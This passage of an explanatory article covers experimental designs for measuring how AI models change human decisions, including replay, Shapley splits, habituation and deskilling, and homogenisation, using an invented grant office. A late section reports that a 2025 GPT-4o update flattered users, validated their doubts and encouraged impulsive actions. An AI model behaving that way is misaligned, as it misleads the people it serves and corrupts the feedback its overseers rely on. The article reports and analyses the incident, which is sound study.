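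These models date from 2023, so the 51% figure is a poor guide to current ones, though the method is still useful. The split also depends on the task. Jahani and colleagues added a second experiment in the version published in *Information Systems Research* in 2026, bringing the total to 3,750 participants. In it, people designed a logo for a hypothetical organisation instead of copying a picture. The better model accounted for over 90% of the gain, and changes to people's prompts accounted for only about 7%. Automatically rewriting the prompts helped slightly. A precise description matters more when there is one right picture than when many logos would do.

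Neither split includes every way users respond. In the copying task, everyone had to make ten attempts and the main analysis used only the first ten, so it could not show whether people stopped sooner with a better model. The picture was also the final outcome, whereas in the grant office someone still has to read the summary and decide. Replaying an officer's request on model B would produce a new summary but no decision. To measure the effect on decisions, the foundation would have to show the replayed summaries to officers who had not seen those files before.

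### Why the split depends on the order

Suppose the officers write their own requests for summaries, and an expert panel scores the summaries out of 100. The old prompts are the requests they wrote for the old model, and the new prompts are the ones they wrote for the new model. The scores are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 50 | 56 |
| New prompts | 51 | 62 |

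The total gain is 12 points. If the foundation changes the model first, the score rises from 50 to 56, so the model gets credit for 6 points and the prompts for the remaining 6. If it changes the prompts first, they add 1 point, and the model then adds 11. The same four scores can therefore be used to credit the model with half of the gain or 92% of it, depending on the order of the changes.

The discrepancy comes from the part of the gain that appears only when both change:

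62 − 56 − 51 + 50 = 5 points

Whichever change comes second gets credit for these 5 points. For example, the new prompts might ask for a comparison of budgets, which only the new model can do well.

The same thing happens with the real scores. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 higher on DALL-E 2 than the original DALL-E 2 prompts did, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). Changing the prompts first would therefore attribute 0.0144 of the 0.0164 gain to the model, or 88% instead of 51%. The 51% is the share of the gain that people would get from the upgrade if they kept writing the prompts they wrote for the old model.

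One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the invented example, the model's share is (6 + 11) / 2 = 8.5 points and the prompts' share is (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, which add up to 12. For the image generators, the model's share would be about 70%.

Averaging gives both orders equal weight, so it splits the 5 joint points evenly between the model and the prompts. Nothing in the data requires an even split. People usually get a new model before they learn to write prompts for it, so the foundation might care little about the other order.

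With only two factors, reporting all four scores is better. Upgrading the model alone would gain 6 points, teaching officers the new prompts alone would gain 1, and doing both would gain 12. None of these choices would gain 8.5 points, the model's Shapley value. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If the new prompts scored 44 on the old model instead of 51, they would lower its score by 6 points and raise the new model's by 6. Their Shapley value would be zero, despite their large effect on both models' scores.

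Filling in these four cells for how officers *check* summaries requires an experiment with people, because replay cannot apply a recording of someone's checking to a different summary. Half of the officers would practise with model A and half with model B. The foundation would then randomly give each officer one of the two models for a short test, without saying which. The test has to be short because officers will soon adapt to the model they are testing. The experiment would also need far more than the foundation's 20 officers, who would provide only five per cell.

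### Workflows with several model-run steps

An embedded model often performs several steps. In the invented office, it might extract the budget figures, write the summary and then suggest a rating. The foundation can measure the total effect by replacing the model in all three steps. To find which steps cause it, the foundation can replace the model in one step at a time and then in combinations. With two possible models for each of the three steps, there are 2³ = 8 versions of the workflow.

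Testing one step at a time can miss a step that matters. Suppose the old model in the rating step ignores the budget figures. A better model in the extraction step would then change no ratings until the foundation also replaced the model in the rating step. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) addresses this problem in a system that allocates investments by replacing individual components with ideal versions. If a replacement improves the result, the original component was limiting the system. If it doesn't, the paper classes the component as "unresolved", because a later step may be ignoring its output.

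Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, tested every combination for an agent with four steps. The planning step divides the task into parts, the reasoning step works out what to do next, the action step turns that into commands, and the reflection step reviews what went wrong. The researchers started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every step. They then put a stronger model into each of the 16 possible combinations of steps and measured how many tasks the agent completed. For each step, the Shapley value is the average gain from upgrading it, taken over all 24 orders in which one could upgrade the four steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, the values in percentage points were:

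| Step given the stronger model | Operating-system tasks | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +7.8 | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | +45.8 | +13.1 |
| Action | +7.1 | +44.2 |
| Reflection | −0.8 | +4.2 |
| Success rate, before and after | 1.0% → 60.8% | 18.0% → 83.4% |

The same swap therefore affected results mainly through reasoning in one kind of task and through action in the other. With only 102 operating-system tasks, the −0.8 for reflection amounts to less than one task and is not evidence of harm.

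The algebra problems show why it matters to test upgrades in combination. Upgrading only the planning step lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%. Upgrading planning and action together raised it to 63.2%, and upgrading reasoning as well raised it to 78.0%. Someone who had upgraded only the planning step might have concluded that the stronger model didn't help.

These values depend on the default model, and they changed when Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-control tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default. The rankings of test models under the two defaults still agreed on 91.7% of pairs for reasoning, but on only 58.3% for reflection. Random rankings would agree on about half the pairs. All of these models are now old, so the numbers matter less than the experiment's design.

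A large value for a step may also reflect how much the other steps depend on it, rather than how good the new model is at it. *SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the individual steps of an agent's written instructions, warns that removing one step from a tightly connected workflow can make the whole workflow fail. The step then gets a large value however well it works. Replacing a model is less drastic than removing a step, but a very weak model can have much the same effect. Llama 3 8B completed only about one of the 102 operating-system tasks, so part of the 45.8 points may reflect how badly it reasoned. A foundation replacing one competent model with another can expect smaller values.

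Whether a step helps can depend on the model that runs it, as the effect of a harness did in the coding study. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. On questions that required looking up several facts, scored from 0 to 1, planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, compared with +0.177 for tool use. Adding a reflection step to an agent with tools lowered a small Llama model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger one's by the same amount. The result for the larger model comes from a single run, but ten runs confirmed that reflection hurt the smaller one.

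None of these tests included a human decision-maker. If the foundation divided its 1,000 files among eight versions of the workflow, each would get 125, and the margin of error on the difference in funding rates between two versions would be about 12 percentage points. As with the neutral prompts, the foundation should first run every version without officers, then test only the versions that differ most with officers.

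### Why replay breaks down in a conversation

Replay suits single requests. In the image experiment, a participant might have written a tenth prompt in response to nine disappointing pictures, but that prompt was still a complete description that another generator could use. In a conversation, however, the user's later messages often make sense only as replies to what the model wrote.

Suppose an officer asks whether the rural clinic can afford a nurse. Model A replies "Which year do you mean?", and she types "the second one". Model B would have answered for every year. If the foundation replays her messages to model B, "the second one" no longer answers a question, and the follow-up question she would have sent model B is missing. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) notes that the assistant's answers can also influence how a user words later messages, so even a message that still makes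 sense may have been shaped by model A.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how replaying user messages recorded with one model affects another model's results, in conversations where a simulated user's requirements change along the way. In cases where one model had passed the test and another had failed, the failing model passed 45.8% of the time when given the user messages from the passing model's conversation. When the passing model was given the user messages from the failing model's conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. Only 3.6% of results changed when models received user messages from their own earlier conversations. The recorded messages evidently carried over some of the first model's success or failure, which a replay would have attributed to the second model. The effect may differ in size with real people.

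Agents that use tools create a further problem. If model A searched for the clinic's accounts and model B searches for its staff list, the recorded result doesn't match model B's search. The replay method in *Tokengeist* (2026) handles this by generating up to eight attempts at each tool call and keeping the first that matches the original. In 16.4% to 20.2% of the assistant's turns, the method also needed an added instruction telling the model whether to call a tool or write a reply. These steps keep the conversation coherent, but in a model swap they would suppress some of the differences the experimenter wants to measure.

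Researchers can still use replay to answer the narrower question of how a model's earlier replies in a conversation affect its final answer. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the recorded user messages and replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Final answers improved by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that a model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse. According to the paper, this effect applies only to the recorded messages and excludes any later adaptation by the user.

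The foundation could safely replay each officer's first message, since it does not depend on either model's replies. But first messages often leave out necessary information, as they did in the Oxford study, and this test would miss how well each model draws it out. To test the rest of the conversation, the foundation needs officers who can respond to what they read. It could start every conversation with model A and, after the third reply, randomly continue with either A or B. The two groups' conversations would be comparable up to that point. The difference between the groups' decisions would then be the effect of switching models from the fourth reply onward, including how the officers respond to the switch.

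## Effects that grow, fade or remain with repeated use

An officer's hundredth decision with model A may differ from her first, even if the model and the kind of application stay the same. She may have found the ratings reliable and stopped reading the budgets herself. Or she may have seen so many poor ratings that she now ignores them all, a pattern called alert fatigue in hospitals. She may also have learned that model A judges budgets well and small rural projects badly, and started following it only on budgets. An experiment that averages all her decisions mixes early and late behaviour, and one that stops after ten files measures only early behaviour.

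Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the assistance changed with repeated use or lingered after the assistance ended. Yet in every trial at least one person used the assistance more than once, and the median trial asked each person for 28 decisions. The figure of 51 is somewhat rough, because an AI research tool first classified the trials and one of the researchers then corrected 36 of its entries on this point.

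### Four effects instead of one

Suppose a panel of experts has judged the invented applications, and an officer's accuracy is the share of her decisions that match the panel's. Her accuracy can depend on whether she has the model now and on whether she had it before:

| Invented accuracy | Has the model now | Does not have it now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it before | 76% | 70% |
| Had it for every earlier file | 72% | 67% |

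Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each a difference between two of these cells. In their notation, slightly simplified, Y is the outcome of the current decision. The digits in brackets show whether the officer had the model (1) or not (0) for each decision so far, ending with the current one.

- Global effect: τ = E[Y(1,…,1,1)] − E[Y(0,…,0,0)] = 72 − 70 = +2 points
- Immediate effect: δ = E[Y(0,…,0,1)] − E[Y(0,…,0,0)] = 76 − 70 = +6 points
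- Habituation effect: Δ = E[Y(1,…,1,1)] − E[Y(0,…,0,1)] = 72 − 76 = −4 points
- Skilling effect: λ = E[Y(1,…,1,0)] − E[Y(0,…,0,0)] = 67 − 70 = −3 points

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, τ = δ + Δ, because the 76% cancels.

To decide whether to introduce the model permanently, the foundation needs τ, and can then weigh the gain of two correct decisions per 100 against the cost. A one-day trial with new users would estimate δ instead, and make the model look three times as useful as it is in long-term use. The habituation effect of −4 means that the initial benefit shrinks by four correct decisions per 100 with use, a loss that training might recover. The skilling effect of −3 means that officers who lose the model after long use make three more mistakes per 100 files than officers who never had it.

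If the model went offline, accuracy among experienced users would fall from 72% to 67%, a drop of τ − λ = 5 points. This is larger than the model's 2-point benefit because these officers' accuracy without the model has fallen by 3 points.

A positive δ with a negative Δ, as here, can occur because users increasingly rely on the model or because they increasingly ignore it. If no decisions are contrarian, as Wang and Baiocchi assume for this calculation, new users might yield to the model on 20% of files and gain an average of 30 points of accuracy on each, which gives the 6-point immediate effect. If long use leads them to yield on 40% of files with an average gain of only 5 points, the effect falls to 2 points because they follow too much bad advice. The effect also falls to 2 points if they still gain 30 points per file but yield on just under 7% of files, because they ignore good advice.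 The foundation can distinguish the two cases by recording the hidden ratings, since agreement with the model would rise in the first and fall in the second. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, and suggest showing the recommendation only on cases where people are likely to benefit from it.

The opposite pattern, a negative δ with a positive Δ, suggests that people need time to learn the tool. If the trial is short, the foundation might reject a model that would have helped its officers after a month. A clearer screen or practice on old applications could help officers learn the tool faster.

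Measuring habituation requires some officers to start using the model late, because the model's effect can change between the first month and the sixth for other reasons. Officers without the model also gain experience, and the applications may change. Suppose the benefit for continuous users falls from 6 points to 2 over the six months. If officers who first receive the model in the sixth month gain only 3 points, then 3 points of the fall have other causes, and the habituation effect is −1 point.

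### The stepped double wedge design

Wang and Baiocchi propose an experiment with both late starts and early withdrawals. They call the design "double" because it adds withdrawals to the "stepped wedge" trials that medical researchers already use, in which groups begin a treatment at different times.

Suppose the foundation divides its 1,000 files into five periods, so that each of the 20 officers decides on ten files per period. It randomly assigns each officer a schedule before the first period. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the group sizes, which keeps the worst-case error across the four effects as small as possible, gives roughly these numbers:

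- Three officers have the model in all five periods.
- Three never have it.
- Eight begin without it, and two of them receive it at the start of each of periods 2, 3, 4 and 5, then keep it.
- Six begin with it and lose it for good, one in each of periods 2 and 3 and two in each of periods 4 and 5.

In each period after the first, the foundation can estimate every effect by comparing two groups. In period 4, the comparisons would be:

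| Effect | Group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | 5 officers who have had the model in every period so far | 5 who have never had it so far |
| Immediate, δ | 2 who receive it for the first time in period 4 | The same 5 who have never had it |
| Habituation, Δ | 5 who have had it in every period so far | 2 who receive it for the first time |
| Skilling, λ | 2 who have just lost it | 5 who have never had it so far |

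An officer who will receive the model in period 5 counts as "never had it" until then, so the study can recruit somewhat fewer officers. But none of these comparisons include the six officers who changed condition in period 2 or 3.

The design therefore estimates τ less precisely than a simpler one would. If the foundation wanted only τ, it could give ten officers the model throughout, give the other ten no model, and use all 20 in every period. In the double wedge, only six of the 20 still count towards τ in period 5. Even if officers did not differ from one another, the margin of error for that period would grow from about 13 points either way to about 23.

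The skilling effect is even harder to measure. In period 5, the estimate comes from two officers with 20 files between them and three officers with 30, so the margin is about 26 points, while the effect is only 3. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require around 1,500 officers. Averaging the estimates from the four periods would reduce the margin for the foundation's own 20 officers to about 14 points, but it would mix people who had used the model for one period with people who had used it for four. An office of this size would have to join a larger trial to measure deskilling.

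### Why case-by-case assignment misses the long-run effect

A cheaper experiment switches the model on for a random half of each officer's files. Raji and Liu argued that officers who see the model only some of the time may respond to it differently than if they always saw it. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of the resulting error under three simple forms of adaptation.

In their model of automation bias, people follow the recommendation more often the more they have seen it. When the officer sees no rating, she agrees with it with probability q₀. When she sees it, the probability is

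q₀ + β_Z + β_S × S

where β_Z is the pull of a rating on someone who has never seen one, S is her past exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, and β_S is the strength of the added pull. After each file, S moves towards 1 if the officer saw a rating and towards 0 if she did not:

new S = ρ × old S + (1 − ρ) × (1 if she saw the rating, 0 if not)

Take q₀ = 0.5, β_Z = 0.1, β_S = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, and suppose the model is right on 80% of files. Each time the officer switches to the model's view, she gains a correct decision with probability 0.8 and loses one with probability 0.2, a net gain of 0.6. Multiplying the rise in agreement by 0.6 gives the effect on accuracy:

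| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S if the model is always on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| True effect of having it always on | 6 points | 12 | 15 | 16.5 | 18 |
| Average S if a coin toss decides | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.5 |
| Effect measured by coin toss | 6 points | 9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12 |

The experiment measures the effect correctly on the first file but underestimates it after that, because no participant sees the rating as often as a full-time user does. Its long-run estimate is 12 points instead of 18. The long-run error is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β_S, where p is the share of files with the rating shown and μ is the model's accuracy. Here that is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or −6 points. Showing the rating on 90% of files would reduce the error to −1.2 points but leave few files without it for comparison.

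In this model, growing reliance improves accuracy, because the officer defers to good and bad advice alike and most of the advice is good. In the earlier grant example, accuracy fell with use, which reliance could explain only if officers had started deferring to the AI on files where it was less accurate than they were.

If people instead grow tired of the model's mistakes (β_S = −0.2), the coin-toss experiment overstates the long-run effect by 1.2 points with these numbers. This can happen only if people find out quickly when the model was wrong, and grant officers seldom do. If people learn to follow good advice more and bad advice less, the experiment understates the effect by 10 points. Wang and Baiocchi offer these processes as illustrations, and real behaviour is more complicated than any of them.

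A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. In simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed more than about 175 decision-makers to give a smaller typical error for τ than case-by-case assignment when β_S was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when β_S was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89. A small organisation that wants to estimate only τ could therefore consider giving each officer the model for every case or for none, which avoids the bias of case-by-case assignment without spreading people over ten schedules. Neither of these simpler designs directly estimates the other three effects.

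The framework covers algorithms that stay fixed during the trial and recommend one of a few discrete actions. Many language-model tools do neither, as Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge. The invented rating fits well enough if the foundation keeps the same model version throughout and turns the rating into a recommendation to fund or reject. A chat assistant that remembers each officer's preferences would not fit. After six months, a long-time user and a new user would have assistants that behave differently, so the difference between their decisions would reflect both the officer's adaptation and the assistant's.

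### Experienced doctors after using AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where image-recognition software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors use this software repeatedly for the same kind of decision, though it is not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed *without* the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

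The study was not randomised, so the season, a change in the patients or some other trend could have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Two secondary measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. However, a non-significant result does not rule out a decline, particularly for rarer findings. The small number of doctors is a more serious problem. The confidence interval almost exactly matches one calculated by treating all 1,443 procedures as independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty if some doctors changed more than others.

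*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After removal |
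|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate after it was removed, 36.3%, was higher than before they had it, mostly because the weaker detectors did a smaller share of the procedures. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 299 of the 678 procedures in the first phase and 56 of the 476 in the last. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 1.03 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), so there was no clear change.

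For experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found (adjusted ratio 0.69) therefore seems unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible. The experienced Norwegians also did not detect more with the software. They may have paid too little attention to the software to lose anything from using it.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit both results, but a seasonal dip in Poland would too.

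Neither study measures the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, because neither had a group of doctors who never used the software over the same period. This matters most for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, whose last phase came about 17 months after their first. Doctors at that stage might have improved a good deal through practice alone. If they would have improved without the software but did not improve with it, the skilling effect was negative even though their performance stayed flat.

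### Randomised tests of unassisted work

Experiments on learning do include a comparison group that never had the AI model. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 to randomly chosen people while they worked on fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

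Much of that 17-point gap may come from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak solver with the assistant could pass by asking it for answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 with the assistant. For the second experiment, they used an unaided test to select people beforehand and gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. Exclusions were then similar in both groups, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%, p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

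Those 6 points are a skilling effect after about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 problems alone, while 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. Having the assistant probably meant they practised less or lost the habit of trying. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may not have bothered to try. People who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but they had chosen to work that way and may have been more motivated from the start.

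A skilling effect can therefore be negative even when people improve. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), every group improved between unassisted tests at the start and end. Their reward rate rose by 1.95 with no AI between the tests, 1.66 with AI and a large penalty for asking for help, and 1.32 with AI and a small penalty. This order would be expected if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. Even the largest difference between groups has a p-value just under 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

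Longer follow-ups have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that in a 2025 experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI while studying raised scores on a later test. One study session improved the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, and access added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Cheating could explain some of the first test's result, since students who had been given access were more likely to break the rules on it.

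The review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, which appears to be the same one. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. As with the hints, participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

Better evidence comes from varying the assistant. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unassisted exam by 17%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. The sign of τ during practice therefore did not predict the sign of λ, and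 λ depended on how the assistant was built.

Students learning a skill may respond differently from professionals who already have it. The invented foundation might find a large skilling effect among officers who joined after model A arrived and none among those with ten years' experience, so it should randomise within each group and report the two separately. It should also keep testing officers for several periods after they lose the model, although the double wedge's estimates use only the first of those periods. If these officers' accuracy were 67% at first but two periods later had returned to 70%, the same as that of officers who never had the model, they would have needed only a short time to readjust. If it stayed at 67%, the foundation would have reason to schedule regular work without the model.

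## What a short experiment cannot show

Habituation and skilling effects come from an officer's own history with the model, so an experimenter can measure them by following officers for long enough. Other effects build up outside the officer, for instance in the applicant pool or the decisions of other foundations that use the same model. A trial that compares officers over a single funding round would miss these effects, however many officers took part.

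### Small tilts that accumulate

Suppose model A's summaries slightly favour urban organisations, and in one funding round they raise the urban share of the invented foundation's grants by 2 percentage points. Organisations that win a grant hire staff and build a track record, which makes them stronger applicants next time. Suppose 90% of the accumulated tilt carries over from each round to the next. The tilt is 2 points after the first round, 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 after the second and 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.4 after the third. After n rounds it is

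2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 2 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

If the model adds 2 points of tilt each round and 10% of the existing tilt fades, the tilt reaches about 13 points after ten rounds. It can never pass 20 points, because at that level the amount that fades each round equals the amount the model adds.

A one-round experiment could measure the 2 points correctly and still leave the carry-over rate unknown. The long-run tilt depends heavily on that rate:

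| Carry-over rate (invented) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 points | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 points | 3.8 | 13 | 20 |
| 95% | 2 points | 3.9 | 16 | 40 |

Adding a second round would not help much. Carry-over rates of 50% and 90% would produce tilts only 0.8 points apart by then, and detecting that difference would take about 30,000 grants in each arm. By the tenth round the gap would be 9 points, and about 240 grants in each arm would be enough, but the foundation would have to keep the arms separate for all ten rounds. If an urban organisation won its first grant from an officer with model A and then applied to an officer without it, it would carry the tilt into the other arm.

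The foundation can estimate part of the carry-over sooner by using its old records to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and checking how much more often the winners got funded in the next round. This would miss carry-over that happens in other ways, such as when rural organisations stop applying. The carry-over rate may also change, for example if officers notice the tilt and correct for it.

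Evidence of compounding in real use is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for a feedback loop between chatbots and their users, and tested whether updates to GPT models sped up the loss of variety in the concepts users discussed. Among the most active 1% of users on a chat platform, all six versions of the analysis showed a faster loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The versions combine different measures of variety and different filters, so they are not independent confirmations.

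### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose three foundations each wrongly reject 20% of sound applications. If their mistakes are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of being rejected by all of them. If all three follow the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. Each foundation's error rate is the same in both cases, so a trial inside any one of them would find no difference.

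Researchers can detect some of this alignment even among people who work alone, by comparing their answers instead of only scoring each one. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English writers composed metaphors without AI, with ideas from a model, or with a model refining their own ideas. The model's ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings but made the metaphors less varied as a group. A researcher who looked only at the ratings might have recommended using the model's ideas without noticing this loss of variety. Having the model refine the writers' own ideas preserved the variety.

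*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. The researchers attributed this to the model proposing similar ideas to different users. Using several assistants might preserve more variety, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) sets out an experiment to test this by comparing writers who have no AI, one general assistant or a pair of specialised ones. The invented foundation could add an arm in which half the officers use model A and half use model B. But mixing the models would preserve little variety if they share the same tendencies.

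Comparing answers does not show what happens when many people act on similar advice at once. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, the finance researcher Xiaoxue He (2026) studied this in the stock market, using 21 ChatGPT outages that occurred during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 and lasted 101 minutes on average. For each stock, the study compared five-minute intervals during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell 5.6% during outages, which suggests a fair number of them were using ChatGPT to trade.

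Share prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at the comparison times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% and firm-specific volatility by 12.1%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT normally makes private investors' beliefs more alike, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

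This evidence is indirect, because the data do not show what anyone asked ChatGPT or which investors used it. The 21 outage days may also have been unusually calm for other reasons, although dropping days with major economic announcements barely changed the fall in trading, and a placebo test on the day before each outage found no significant fall. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also found lower volume and less variable returns during outages, but interpreted them as a sign that investors were trading on *less* information. It found that trading with ChatGPT made share prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He also cites a study of investors in Italy, where losing ChatGPT made the movements of their holdings more correlated, not less. The link between shared use and aligned trading therefore remains uncertain.

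To measure the effect of everyone having the model, an experimenter has to randomise whole teams, markets or regions. Anthropic would have needed to do this in Project Deal to learn how upgrading everyone's model affects prices. The outcome must also describe the group, such as how varied an office's grants are. Each office then provides one measurement of variety per round, whether it decides on 50 applications or 5,000, so the foundation's four offices would provide four measurements per round.

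Comparing whole countries has the same weakness. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada before and after a writing tool arrived, using Australia as the control. The petitions' text changed but their outcomes did not. Users in one country probably had little influence on petitions in another, which limits interference. But Australia was the only control, so any unrelated change there during those months would distort the estimate.

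### Changes in tasks and standards

An experiment with a fixed list of 1,000 applications shows how officers decide on those applications, but not how the foundation might change its process once reading applications takes little time. For example, the foundation might invite 5,000 short proposals and stop visiting applicants.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has worked out how much this choice of tasks can matter. In its example, METR (2026) takes a software engineer with an eight-hour day, who writes four documents and four changes to a program, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a program change and does nothing for documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight program changes. The gain depends on which list of tasks one uses:

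- Old tasks: four documents and four changes took 8 hours before AI and take 6 now, a gain of 33%.
- New tasks: four documents and eight changes would have taken 12 hours and take 8 now, a gain of 50%.

The increase in the *value* of the day's work lies between these figures. If value is the square root of documents times program changes, it rises from 4 to 5.7, or by 41%. The range widens when AI changes the time a task takes by more. If a program change took five hours before AI and takes one now, the gains are 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks.

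A trial on tasks people chose before they had the model tends to understate its value, while a trial on tasks they chose after they had it tends to overstate its value, because some of those tasks were worth doing only once the model made them faster. This assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly, which they often don't.

A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) fits the pattern. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. These self-reported figures are rough, since an earlier METR study found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. An experiment could measure the shift in tasks directly by randomising people or teams, letting them choose their own work for several months, and having judges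 value everything they produced. In such an experiment, the invented foundation would compare a whole year's grants, including those from calls for proposals that would not otherwise have existed.

People's standards can also change. After a year of reading model A's summaries, officers might come to think that a good application is one that summarises well. They would then be more satisfied with their decisions even if an outside panel rated the decisions lower. To check this, the foundation could have officers score 100 old decisions before the model arrives and again every year afterwards. If the scores drift towards model A's ratings only among officers who have the model, the model has probably changed their standards.

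Users' approval was also a poor test of a model OpenAI released in 2025. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had first run an A/B test, in effect a model swap on live users. The small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it, and automated tests of its behaviour looked good, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' signals over the testers' doubts and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

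OpenAI added a reward to the update's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures, so a tendency to please could improve the model's score in both training and testing. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

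The short test period was probably not the main fault, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, and a longer A/B test with the same ratings might have looked just as favourable, because the model was flattering the people who gave the ratings. OpenAI published no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot check this. A foundation that judged model A by how much its officers liked it would run the same risk.

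### Losing the comparison group

All of these remedies need people who work without the model, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR had this problem when it tried to repeat a trial of how AI affects programming speed. In the original trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% *longer* on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

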